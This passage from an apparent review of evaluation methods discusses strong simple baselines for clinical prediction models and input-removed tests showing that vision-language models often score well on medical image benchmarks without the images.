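Using only comparison cases with pressures above 75 mmHg removes the hardest cases. A patient at 70 mmHg may drop below 65 in ten minutes or stay at 70 for an hour. With this selection, any reading of 70 in the data must come from a patient who is about to become hypotensive, so the current pressure is enough to predict the outcome.

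Suppose researchers have 100 moments that preceded hypotension and 900 that did not. Blood pressure was already below 75 in 60 of the 100, and between 65 and 75 in 180 of the 900. An alarm that sounds below 75 catches 60 of the 100 events and raises 180 false alarms, so its specificity is 80% and one alarm in four is correct. If the researchers leave out those 180 moments, its specificity rises to 100% and every alarm is correct.

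The review describes a study of 100 surgical patients in which the index rose as the current pressure fell, with a rank correlation of 0.99 in magnitude. The current pressure alone should therefore have almost the same AUROC as the index. The index's AUROC of 0.89 isn't evidence that it adds anything to the pressure reading already on the monitor.

Randomized trials have found that patients spend less time with low blood pressure when doctors use the index. This is good evidence for acting early, but a plain alarm set somewhat above 65 mmHg might have the same effect. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) describes a prospective study designed to compare the index with such thresholds. The study measured the time between alarm and event, the share of alarms that were correct and the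 share of events missed, which matter more to an anesthetist than AUROC.

Demographic baselines combine a few facts that nearly every record contains. In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines*, presented at a 2025 congress on peer review, Ellis and Patel used age, sex and education to predict 607 diseases in the UK Biobank, a large research database. Adding blood protein measurements raised the average AUROC by 0% to 10% for most of the diseases, which Ellis and Patel consider small given how much results varied between test samples.

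The upper end of that range isn't negligible, so the proteins may be worth measuring for some diseases. But Ellis and Patel also found that data leakage, such as normalizing all the data before setting the test patients aside, raised the average AUROC by 5% to 30%. A mistake in preparing the data could therefore appear to improve a model more than adding the proteins does.

For heart disease and stroke, they used a harder baseline, the risk calculators doctors already have, which combine age with measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The proteins and similar data improved on these calculators by less than 5%.

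### When the outcome depends on the starting value

A single variable can also do well because of how researchers define the outcome. *Longitudinal DLQI trajectory patterns and early risk updating in telepharmacy-monitored psoriasis* (Mercadal-Orfila, Salvador-Pareja and colleagues, 2026) studied people with psoriasis, a chronic skin disease, whom Spanish hospital pharmacies followed remotely. Patients rated how much the disease affected their lives, from 0 (not at all) to 30. The task was to predict which of the 168 patients would improve by at least 4 points within six months, and 70 did.

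The researchers compared seven predictors, four of which appear below. The simplest was a one-line rule that predicts improvement for anyone who starts at 4 or more. The most complex were ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

| Predictor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
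| One-line rule | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.246 |
| Logistic regression on the starting score alone | 0.923 | 0.785 | 0.130 |
| Logistic regression on the starting score and 15 other facts | 0.823 | 0.728 | 0.177 |
| XGBoost on the same 16 inputs | 0.903 | 0.826 | 0.127 |

The one-variable regression has the highest AUROC and XGBoost is slightly ahead on the other two measures, so the two are best treated as tied. The larger regression does much worse than the one-variable regression, probably because 168 patients are too few to estimate the effects of 15 mostly uninformative variables. If the researchers had used only the larger regression as a baseline, XGBoost would have appeared to add 0.08 to the AUROC.

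Mercadal-Orfila and colleagues point out that the starting score has an unfair advantage here. Nobody who starts below 4 can improve by 4 points, so the one-line rule identifies everyone who improves. Its balanced accuracy of 0.791 therefore implies a specificity of about 58%, which means that about 58% of the patients who didn't improve had started too low to do so.

Most of the 0.923 comes from patients who started below 4 and so could not meet the definition of improvement. In 58% of the pairs that AUROC compares, the patient who didn't improve was one of these, so the starting score automatically ranks the pair correctly. Among patients who started at 4 or more, the one-variable model had an AUROC of 0.806. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.806, or about 0.92. The 0.806 is a better measure of how well the starting score predicts improvement in patients who could improve.

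For a different outcome, almost complete relief after six months (a score of 0 or 1), the starting score reached an AUROC of only 0.641. A random forest using early scores and many other facts about the patients reached 0.682, but the score from one more questionnaire, after one month, reached 0.753. This fits the earlier finding that a patient's latest answer is often the best simple forecast.

### Predictions that follow the doctor's suspicion

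Hospital records reflect doctors' decisions as well as patients' conditions. Suppose doctors order a blood culture for 80% of patients who are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and for 10% of other patients. A program that flags every patient with an order has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85. The doctors learn nothing from it, because it flags only patients they already suspect of having an infection.

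*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) brings together evaluations of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used electronic record system. The developer reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, while Wong and colleagues found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found 0.62 when they used every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment.

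The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 isn't an exact measure of how much the model's performance depended on the doctors. Yang and colleagues explain that cutting off the later predictions also changes the mix of patients and the share who develop sepsis. But 0.47 is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants an alarm before its doctors suspect sepsis, and it is no reason to install one.

An updated version of the model did much better in a similar test. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply to the tissues). Unlike the earlier test, this one used the time patients met the criteria as the cutoff if they had no such order before then. Doctors may also have suspected sepsis for some time before they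 ordered anything. Still, the result shows that a sepsis model can keep most of its performance under this kind of test, so the early version's failure doesn't mean that other sepsis models will fail too.

Ordinary checks for data leakage would miss the problem, because leakage means using information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code. A blood culture order is already in the record when the model runs, so using it is legitimate, but the order won't be there for a patient whom no doctor has started to worry about.

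One way to detect this dependence is to build a baseline from the doctors' actions alone. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) did so for about 42.9 million hospital stays, using administrative data and records of what the care team did, without laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Yang and colleagues report that these models came close to published results for models that used the full record. A full model that only matches such a baseline may be repeating the doctors' judgment. It could still be useful for planning beds or staff, but researchers would need separate evidence that it can warn a doctor of something new.

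A model can still use a doctor's suspicion to make predictions after orders are removed from its inputs. A worried doctor also has a patient's blood pressure taken more often, so the number of readings reflects the same suspicion.

### Health records against cancer screening criteria

Complex models do beat single criteria in some fields, such as cancer risk prediction. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost on data from All of Us, a US research program. They used diagnoses recorded at least a year before the cancer was found, which reduces the chance that the model's predictions reflected doctors' existing suspicion of cancer.

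They measured lift, the prevalence of a cancer among the selected people divided by its prevalence in the whole population. For each existing criterion, they set the model to select the same number of people as that criterion did. The last two columns show the share of all cases found, which is lift multiplied by the share of the population selected.

| Cancer and existing criterion | People selected | Lift, criterion | Lift, model | Cases found by criterion | Cases found by model |
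|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic: inherited mutation | 1% | 4.71 | 15.3 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Breast: BRCA mutation | 0.4% | 5.90 | 21.6 | about 2% | about 9% |
| Liver: hepatitis B or C, or cirrhosis | 3% | 15.9 | 22.2 | about 48% | about 67% |
| Lung: smoking history and age 50 to 80 | 23% | 2.59 | 2.89 | about 60% | about 66% |
| Colorectal: age 45 | 64% | 1.39 | 1.38 | about 89% | about 88% |
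| Stomach: family history of stomach cancer | 1% | 6.64 | 4.43 | about 7% | about 4% |

The model finds about three times as many pancreatic cancers as a test for inherited mutations when both select the same number of people. For colorectal cancer, it does as well as age. That comparison could show only a small difference, because a group containing 64% of the population can't have a lift above 1 / 0.64, or 1.56. The stomach cancer result is too uncertain to interpret, with a confidence interval for the model's lift from 0.81 to 8.05.

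Park and colleagues summarize their results as a 3- to 6-fold improvement over traditional risk factors, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparator. The 6-fold figure comes from comparing the model with a family history of any cancer as a predictor of liver cancer, although people with that history had less liver cancer than average. Compared with hepatitis or cirrhosis, which are known major causes, the improvement is 1.4-fold. For lung cancer, the improvement over smoking and age is only 1.1-fold.

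The existing criteria are also yes-or-no rules, while the model uses features selected from about 27,000. A logistic regression on age, sex, smoking and family history would be a fairer baseline, because it could also rank people and select any share of them.

### What makes a simple model a strong baseline

A regression can be too weak to serve as a baseline, as the psoriasis study shows. Wolfrath and colleagues call a baseline strong if a doctor can see directly how it reaches its predictions, the researcher has tuned it for the task, and the evaluation uses suitable measures, including one related to clinical usefulness.

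Tuning matters because an ordinary logistic regression assumes that every extra unit of an input has the same effect on the log-odds of the outcome. If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, the regression can't represent that unless it also includes the square of blood pressure. Wolfrath and colleagues also consider interaction terms, which let the effect of one input depend on another, and extra weight for rare outcomes. When there are many inputs, they recommend a penalty that keeps unhelpful ones from influencing the predictions. They found that medical papers commonly skip these steps. For example, the baselines in the COVID-19 fatality study didn't account for how rare deaths were.

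Wolfrath and colleagues' heart disease example is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Using records of 303 patients from Cleveland, its developers reported an accuracy of 96%, higher than several other neural networks, but they didn't compare it with a strong simple baseline. When Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt the transformer as closely as they could, its accuracy was 90%, compared with 87% for a logistic regression.

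The original test set was a tenth of the data, or about 30 patients. On a test set of that size, 90% is 27 correct answers and 87% is 26, so the transformer's lead would come down to one patient. Wolfrath and colleagues then tested the same models on patients from other hospitals:

| Measure at other hospitals | Transformer | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.80 |
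| Sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Specificity | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The regression has higher accuracy and AUROC but produces more false alarms. Wolfrath and colleagues conclude that the transformer had fitted peculiarities of the Cleveland data. That seems likely, but their version of it was six points less accurate than the published one, so the original might also have done better on other data.

A simple model can also be enough when the dataset is large. Another of their cases is a model that predicts whether someone will test positive for COVID-19, with training and test sets of about 50,000 people each. The published version used gradient-boosted trees, the same family of methods as XGBoost, and had an AUROC of 0.90. A logistic regression with balanced weights performed almost identically to a rebuilt version of the tree model. The only inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the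 person had a fever or was 60 or older. These inputs allow at most a few hundred combinations, so a complex model has little room to improve on a regression.

Some published models perform worse than even untuned simple models. *Reproducibility in critical care* (2017) revisited 28 studies that predicted deaths in intensive care from the same public database. Vollmer and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf logistic regression did better than the published model in 64% of the studies (18 of 28), and off-the-shelf boosted trees did better in 82% (23 of 28).

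These comparisons are inexact because more than half of the studies described their patients so vaguely that the reproduced sample differed in size from the original by over 25%. Some reproduced samples may have been easier to predict, since deaths are easier to predict in some groups of patients than in others. This could explain the whole result only if the simple models had easier samples in a large share of the studies, which is possible. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the simple model on the original patients.

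### Counting diagnoses against reading the whole history

Health records list thousands of diagnoses and prescriptions with their dates. The simplest way to use them is to count how often each kind appears. A transformer can instead process the events in order, as a language model processes words. Recent comparisons of the two approaches differ in how much they find that order improves predictions.

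Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, compared three approaches on EHRSHOT, a public collection of records from Stanford. The first sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counted each patient's entries in each category, once for the past year and once for all earlier years. Two standard methods for tabular data made predictions from the resulting 776 counts per patient. The second approach used CLMBR, a transformer already trained on health records. The third used a language model to summarize each patient's history and a smaller model to make a prediction from the summary.

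The eight tasks included predicting long hospital stays and new diagnoses of pancreatic cancer. With one prediction per patient, made at the earliest possible date, counting had the highest AUROC on five tasks and the language model pipeline on three. Counting also won six of the eight comparisons on average precision. The comparison at the latest possible date left out readmission because it was so rare. Counting won four of the remaining seven tasks on AUROC, but counting and the pipeline each won three on average precision.

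The number of tasks each approach won doesn't show how large the differences were, and Gao and colleagues compared only the best version of each approach on each task. Their language models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better. TabPFN, one of the two models they used with the counts, is also a large pretrained model. The study therefore supports counting as a way to prepare the data more than it supports simple models in general.

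Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, got a very different result with records from Columbia University's hospital. They trained a transformer on about 2.6 million patients and adapted it to six tasks, and it beat a logistic regression trained on counts on all six. The AUROC rose from 0.762 to 0.851 for predicting hospitalization within two years, and from 0.705 to 0.783 for stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. The smallest gain was from 0.937 to 0.950, for death within a year of going home.

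Gains of 5.6 to 8.9 points on five of six tasks are too large to dismiss, but the baseline wasn't strong. Pang and colleagues ran the regression with its software's default settings but tried ten combinations of settings for the transformer on each task. Boosted trees on grouped counts, as in the Stanford study, would have been a harder test. Some of the gap might remain even then, because the transformer had also learned from millions of patients outside each task.

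The cancer study by Park and colleagues is a closer comparison because it gave XGBoost and a related transformer the same kinds of data. For predictions three years ahead, the transformer's AUROC was 0.796 against XGBoost's 0.732 for pancreatic cancer and 0.827 against 0.806 for colorectal cancer, but 0.846 against 0.856 for ovarian cancer. A second transformer, MOTOR, reached 0.845 for pancreatic cancer. MOTOR also had laboratory results, which XGBoost lacked, so its larger lead over XGBoost doesn't come only from a better method.

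*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) lets readers separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Its models predicted every hour whether an intensive care patient would die or need a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure within a day. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.717 and XGBoost 0.749. A neural network using vital signs and laboratory values reached 0.760, and adding radiology reports raised this to 0.786. About two thirds of the network's lead over XGBoost therefore came from the reports, which XGBoost did not have.

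Sadanandan also cites a typical AUROC of 0.65 to 0.75 for early warning scores, which nurses calculate from a few vital signs. That range comes from other patients and partly different outcomes. Calculating such a score for the same patients would have shown much more clearly what the network adds to current practice.

### How much of the gain a simple baseline recovers

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, propose a single number for such comparisons, which they call simple baseline strength:

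strength = (simple baseline's score − trivial baseline's score) / (complex model's score − trivial baseline's score).

A baseline's strength is the skill score with the published model's result in place of a perfect result, so a strength of 1 means the simple baseline matches the complex model.

Researchers took 36 prediction tasks from papers that each introduced a deep learning method in a leading scientific journal. A language model, Claude Opus 5, tried to build a reasonable baseline for each task. It could write and run one program, with 30 minutes of computing time, no graphics processor and no pretrained models. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median.

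The baselines recovered a median of 95.5% of the published method's gain over a trivial baseline, and 85.7% on average. They matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks and recovered less than half of its gain on six. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero would lower the average to 79.6% but leave the median unchanged.

None of the 36 tasks involves predicting a patient's diagnosis or outcome. Most concern molecules, genes or materials, so 95.5% isn't an estimate for medicine. The instructions also didn't require the baselines to be simple, and some weren't. Of the 157 successful programs, 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Many of the baselines would fail Wolfrath and colleagues' condition that a doctor can see how the model works.

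The language model also had some information that an independent researcher might lack. The task descriptions stated the published score to beat for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, though the model never had the test answers. It may also have been trained on the papers or data. Ellington and colleagues found no program in the main experiment that used a published score, but they can't rule out an effect of earlier training.

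The formula is still useful for medical models. The table applies it to studies from this section, using chance as the trivial baseline.

| Task | Simple baseline | Complex model | Strength by AUROC | Strength by average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in psoriasis | Regression on the starting score | XGBoost | 105% | 103% |
| Death within a year of going home | Regression on counts | CEHR-XGPT | 97% | 89% |
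| Heart bypass surgery within a year | Regression on counts | CEHR-XGPT | 83% | 55% |
| Deterioration in intensive care | Logistic regression | Neural network with reports | 76% | 36% |
| Hospitalization within two years | Regression on counts | CEHR-XGPT | 75% | 43% |
| Readmission with heart failure | Regression on counts | CEHR-XGPT | 70% | 64% |

The simple baselines recover at least 70% of the gain in AUROC on every task, but as little as 36% of the gain in average precision. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where the complex models seem to have their largest advantage. If a hospital can follow up only its highest-risk patients, that advantage may justify using a complex model.

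A baseline can match a published model and still predict badly if the published model is weak. In one of Ellington and colleagues' tasks, for example, the deep learning method explained only about 21% of the variance in how fast enzymes work.

### When a tie is good enough

When two models perform equally well, the simpler one is usually the better choice because it is easier to run and check. In the psoriasis study, a clinic could collect one questionnaire score instead of 16 facts and predict almost as well. But Vollmer and colleagues argue that a model may be worth having at equal accuracy if it needs less data, and that argument can also favor a complex model.

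CEHR-XGPT can predict an outcome without being trained on that task. It generates 50 possible continuations of a patient's record, and the share in which the outcome occurs becomes the predicted risk. For predicting heart failure in people with diabetes, it did only as well as the logistic regression on counts, but the regression was trained on tens of thousands of patients whose outcomes were known. A hospital that wanted to predict a new outcome could use CEHR-XGPT before collecting any data on which patients had that outcome, provided that someone had already trained the model on millions of records.

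The colorectal cancer result, in which a model using health records did about as well as age alone, is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues argue that their model could still be valuable because it has no age limit and might find cancers in people under 45, among whom these cancers are becoming more common. An age rule finds none of those cancers, so the model wouldn't need to be very accurate to improve on it. But most people in the comparison were older, and a model can match the age rule overall while ranking younger people poorly. Supporting the argument would require a test among people under 45, against a baseline that can distinguish their levels of risk, such as family history.

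## Testing image and language models without the image

The baselines so far replace a model with something simpler. Researchers can also keep the model and remove the images, asking the same questions without the scan to see how much of the score remains. This input-removed baseline matters most for vision-language models, which give written answers to written questions about an image.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are usually compared with random guessing, which gets 25% with four options and 20% with five. That baseline is too easy to beat, because some questions can be answered without the image. Suppose a question describes a 65-year-old smoker who has lost weight and is coughing up blood, and the options are lung cancer, asthma, a broken rib and a collapsed lung. Most people would pick lung cancer without looking at the X-ray. In other questions, the wording hints at the answer,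 or "yes" is right more often than "no".

*MedQA-MM* (2026) reports what GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scores on medical questions with different parts of the input:

| What GPT-5.4 receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 32.1% |
| Options and image | 52.3% |
| Options and question text | 61.6% |
| Options, question text and image | 73.3% |

The image adds 20 points when the model has no question text but only 12 when it does, because the text and image contain some of the same information. Removing the image therefore measures what the image adds to the text, which can be much less than the information it contains.

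A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored 53.8% using only the questions and answer options. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 48.0% with the images included. MedGemma would appear to have learned to read the images if it were compared only with random guessing.

### Four leading models without their images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks, which are standard question sets for comparing models. Three were medical, and the others covered academic subjects and videos. The prompts stayed the same, so nothing told the models that an image was missing. The models often described one anyway and based their answers on it, which the researchers call a mirage. They define

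mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without the images, the four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks toward the top.

These percentages look worse than they are, because the mirage score doesn't subtract chance. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. If a model got 70% of them right with images and 50% right by guessing at random without them, its mirage score would be 71%.

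The table shows three of the models on three benchmarks. The accuracies without images are calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MicroVQA (microscopy)** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
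| **MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine)** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| **MMMU-Pro (academic subjects)** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so chance accuracy is 20%. Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its raw accuracy but only 52% of its accuracy above chance, which is still a lot for a test of image reading.

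Gemini 3 Pro is an exception to Asadi and colleagues' claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. Their own counts contradict the claim for this model on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from different runs than the averages, so the 70–80% figure is best treated as approximate.

The score without images also depends on what researchers tell the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. Without this notice, the model did better in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. The researchers infer that a model told to guess relies on obvious clues, while one that behaves as if it had an image also uses hidden patterns in the questions.

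The paper acknowledges that this mechanism wasn't tested directly. The notice also included an instruction to write down reasons, and any change of prompt can shift accuracy. Whatever the cause, developers who use a guessing prompt to weed out questions that don't need an image will probably miss some. It is safer to run the test with both prompts and use the higher score as the baseline.

### A text-only model at the top of a chest X-ray benchmark

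A model that guesses without training on the benchmark uses only some of the clues in the text. Asadi and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen test questions, the trained model outperformed every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

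Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *ReXVQA* that the best model they compared, a small version of MedGemma, reached 83.2% accuracy. On a sample of 200 cases, it scored 83.8% and the best of three human readers scored 77.3%. The researchers called this a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance, but the readers were residents, who are still training as radiologists.

The way the researchers made the questions probably explains much of the text-only result. GPT-4o wrote them, including the wrong options, from radiologists' reports. A model trained on 100,000 such questions can learn what GPT-4o's correct answers tend to look like, which the residents had no chance to do. More than a third of the questions also test whether a finding is absent, which is usually true of rare findings.

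Radiologists checked samples of the questions and, in 200 of them, found only one that didn't match its X-ray. But a question can match its X-ray and still be answerable from its wording alone. A score of 83% on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The text-only model's higher score also doesn't mean that it knows more radiology than a resident.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

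Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It first runs all the models under comparison without images and deletes every question that at least one of them answers correctly. It then tests the models with images on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only model and deletes the questions it can answer too.

Without the extra step, B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks. After the cleaning, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA. The ranking of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed on two benchmarks, though their scores after the cleaning were close on both. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led by 8 points before the cleaning and trailed by about one point after it, or about five of 428 questions.

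B-Clean deleted some questions only because a model guessed the answer by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would delete about half of a benchmark even if the text of its questions held no clues to the answers.

Accuracy on the remaining questions also can't be compared with chance, because the cleaning lowers it. Every model got all of these questions wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score 0%, not 20%. Questions with a wrong answer key are also likely to remain, which lowers accuracy further. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA therefore doesn't mean that it is worse than random guessing at reading microscope images.

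Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models left out of the cleaning. Adding a new model to the comparison means repeating the cleaning. Asadi also told Tangermann, in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, that every benchmark will become vulnerable over time because its test questions may end up in later models' training data.

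### Journal cases with the wrong options or the wrong image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM cases but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA cases. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that most JAMA cases could be solved from the text.

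The researchers then picked 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that the image was necessary. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o got 3.4% without it, because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is sensible when the image is missing, but it makes an input-removed baseline lower than what a model could score from the text alone.

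To find out how GPT-5 scored 37.7% without images, Gu and colleagues changed the answer options. Shuffling them lowered the score to 32.0%. Replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions lowered it to exactly 20%, while the score with images rose to 90.9%. GPT-5's advantage without images therefore came from the original set of options. It may have remembered some published cases, since a question such as "What is the diagnosis?" is recognizable only by its options.

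In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they take as a sign of brittle links between images and answers. But the result is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right about only one, so its two accuracies could total at most 100%. GPT-5's total 135%, so it got both versions right for at least 35% of the questions.

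### Swapping chest X-rays between patients

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a larger scale in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five took both image and text, two were text-only controls, and one used only the image.

They also calculated that always answering "no" would be right 52.0% of the time and always answering "yes" 48.0%. The stronger text-only control, a version of MedGemma without image input, scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five multimodal systems.

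However, the 55.3% excludes questions for which the control gave no answer, often because it output a request for the image instead. Counting those as wrong lowers the figure to 49.8%, below the score for always answering "no".

The control's score also depended heavily on the mix of questions. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%. This was higher than the multimodal systems that used the image, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On another 1,400 questions with a more even mix of present and absent findings, it scored 46.4%, while always answering "no" would have scored 53.6%.

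Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the X-ray. They also replaced each X-ray with another patient's in two ways. In one swap, the new patient had the same label for the finding in question, so the correct answer stayed the same. In the other, the new patient had the opposite label, so a system that read the X-ray should change its answer.

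| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image necessary | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 52.0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
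| Always "yes" | 48.0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med received every X-ray but answered "yes" regardless of what it showed. Mistral Small changed its answers about equally often whether or not the swapped-in X-ray had the same finding, so its changes had little to do with the finding. Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma responded to the label, but each still kept about half of its originally correct answers when the new X-ray made them wrong.

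The difference between the last two columns equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays. It is zero for any system that answers from the question alone, however common the finding is, so it is a better test than raw accuracy. But the replacement X-rays can differ in more than the finding. Sicker patients tend to have more tubes and portable X-rays, and a system might respond to those.

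The results of removing the image would have been harder to interpret here. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three systems that used the image said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy was the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. With a different mix of questions, the same behavior could have produced almost any score.

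The researchers also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers from the same three systems, while a black rectangle of equal size in a corner changed 3% to 10%. Two radiologists who read a sample of the covered X-rays changed 38% and 13% of their own correct answers. The rest of an X-ray therefore often holds enough evidence for a correct answer, so a system that uses the finding may still keep many of its answers when the finding is covered.

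The image-only system beat every other system in balanced accuracy on the questions they shared. It consisted of a logistic regression for each finding, using features from an existing image network. A developer who compared a vision-language model only with other vision-language models would have missed this result.

### Models that give everyone the same answer

Readers can easily miss in a table of accuracies that LLaVA-Med always answers "yes", and language models that read health records can also give the same answer every time. In *ReMedi*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict outcomes from hospital records and compared it with models that were only prompted. One task was to predict whether a patient would die during the next hospital visit.

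When asked for a direct answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted death for nearly every patient. It flagged 99.6% of the patients who died, but its specificity was 0.8%. MedReason, a medical language model, flagged 100% of the deaths and had a specificity of 1%. Both models had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 51%.

The two models' raw accuracies were 49.3% and 37.4%. In the full dataset, 27% of patients died, so always predicting survival would be 73% accurate. But the published rates imply that 37% to 49% of the test patients died, depending on the model. Even then, always predicting survival would be 51% to 63% accurate, better than either model.

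Cao and colleagues describe the prompted models as guessing almost at random. But on the second task, predicting readmission within 15 days, the macro-F1 scores suggest that the models mostly gave the same answer for every patient. Half of the patients in that dataset were readmitted, so a constant answer is as accurate as a coin toss but has a lower macro-F1.

| Predictor of readmission | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
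|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always "readmitted" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.333 |
| MedGemma | 99.2% | 0.3% | 50.1% | 0.336 |
| MedReason | 98.3% | 2.7% | 50.1% | 0.356 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning first | 99.2% | 3.1% | 50.3% | 0.361 |

All three models behave much more like a constant answer than a coin toss, and the prompt may be the cause. When Gemini reasoned step by step before predicting deaths, its specificity rose from 0.8% to 58.9%, while its sensitivity fell only to 83.5%. For readmission, however, reasoning cut its specificity from 44% to 3%. A low score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot predict patients' outcomes.

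A model can also answer "no" for nearly every image. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six models on 247 X-rays, of which 154 showed a nodule. One model found a single nodule, and the best found 27% of them. Even with no false alarms, the best model would have been right on only about 55% of the X-rays, while answering "nodule" every time would be right on 62%. The models were asked for a general report, so they might have found more if asked specifically about nodules.

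### Is the benchmark or the model at fault?

It is legitimate for a model to use some of the information in the text. Radiologists usually know a patient's age and symptoms, and a good doctor would use them. GPT-5's 82.9% on the JAMA cases without images may largely reflect medical knowledge. But doctors in a clinic don't get a list of five diagnoses that includes the correct one, so a score that depends on the wrong options won't carry over to their work. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options, accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20%, the chance level, which shows that cues in those options can account for all of the accuracy above chance.

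Even when the text cues are legitimate, the text-only score is the right baseline for judging what the image adds. A hospital that already has the patient's history needs to know how much better the model does when it also has the scan.

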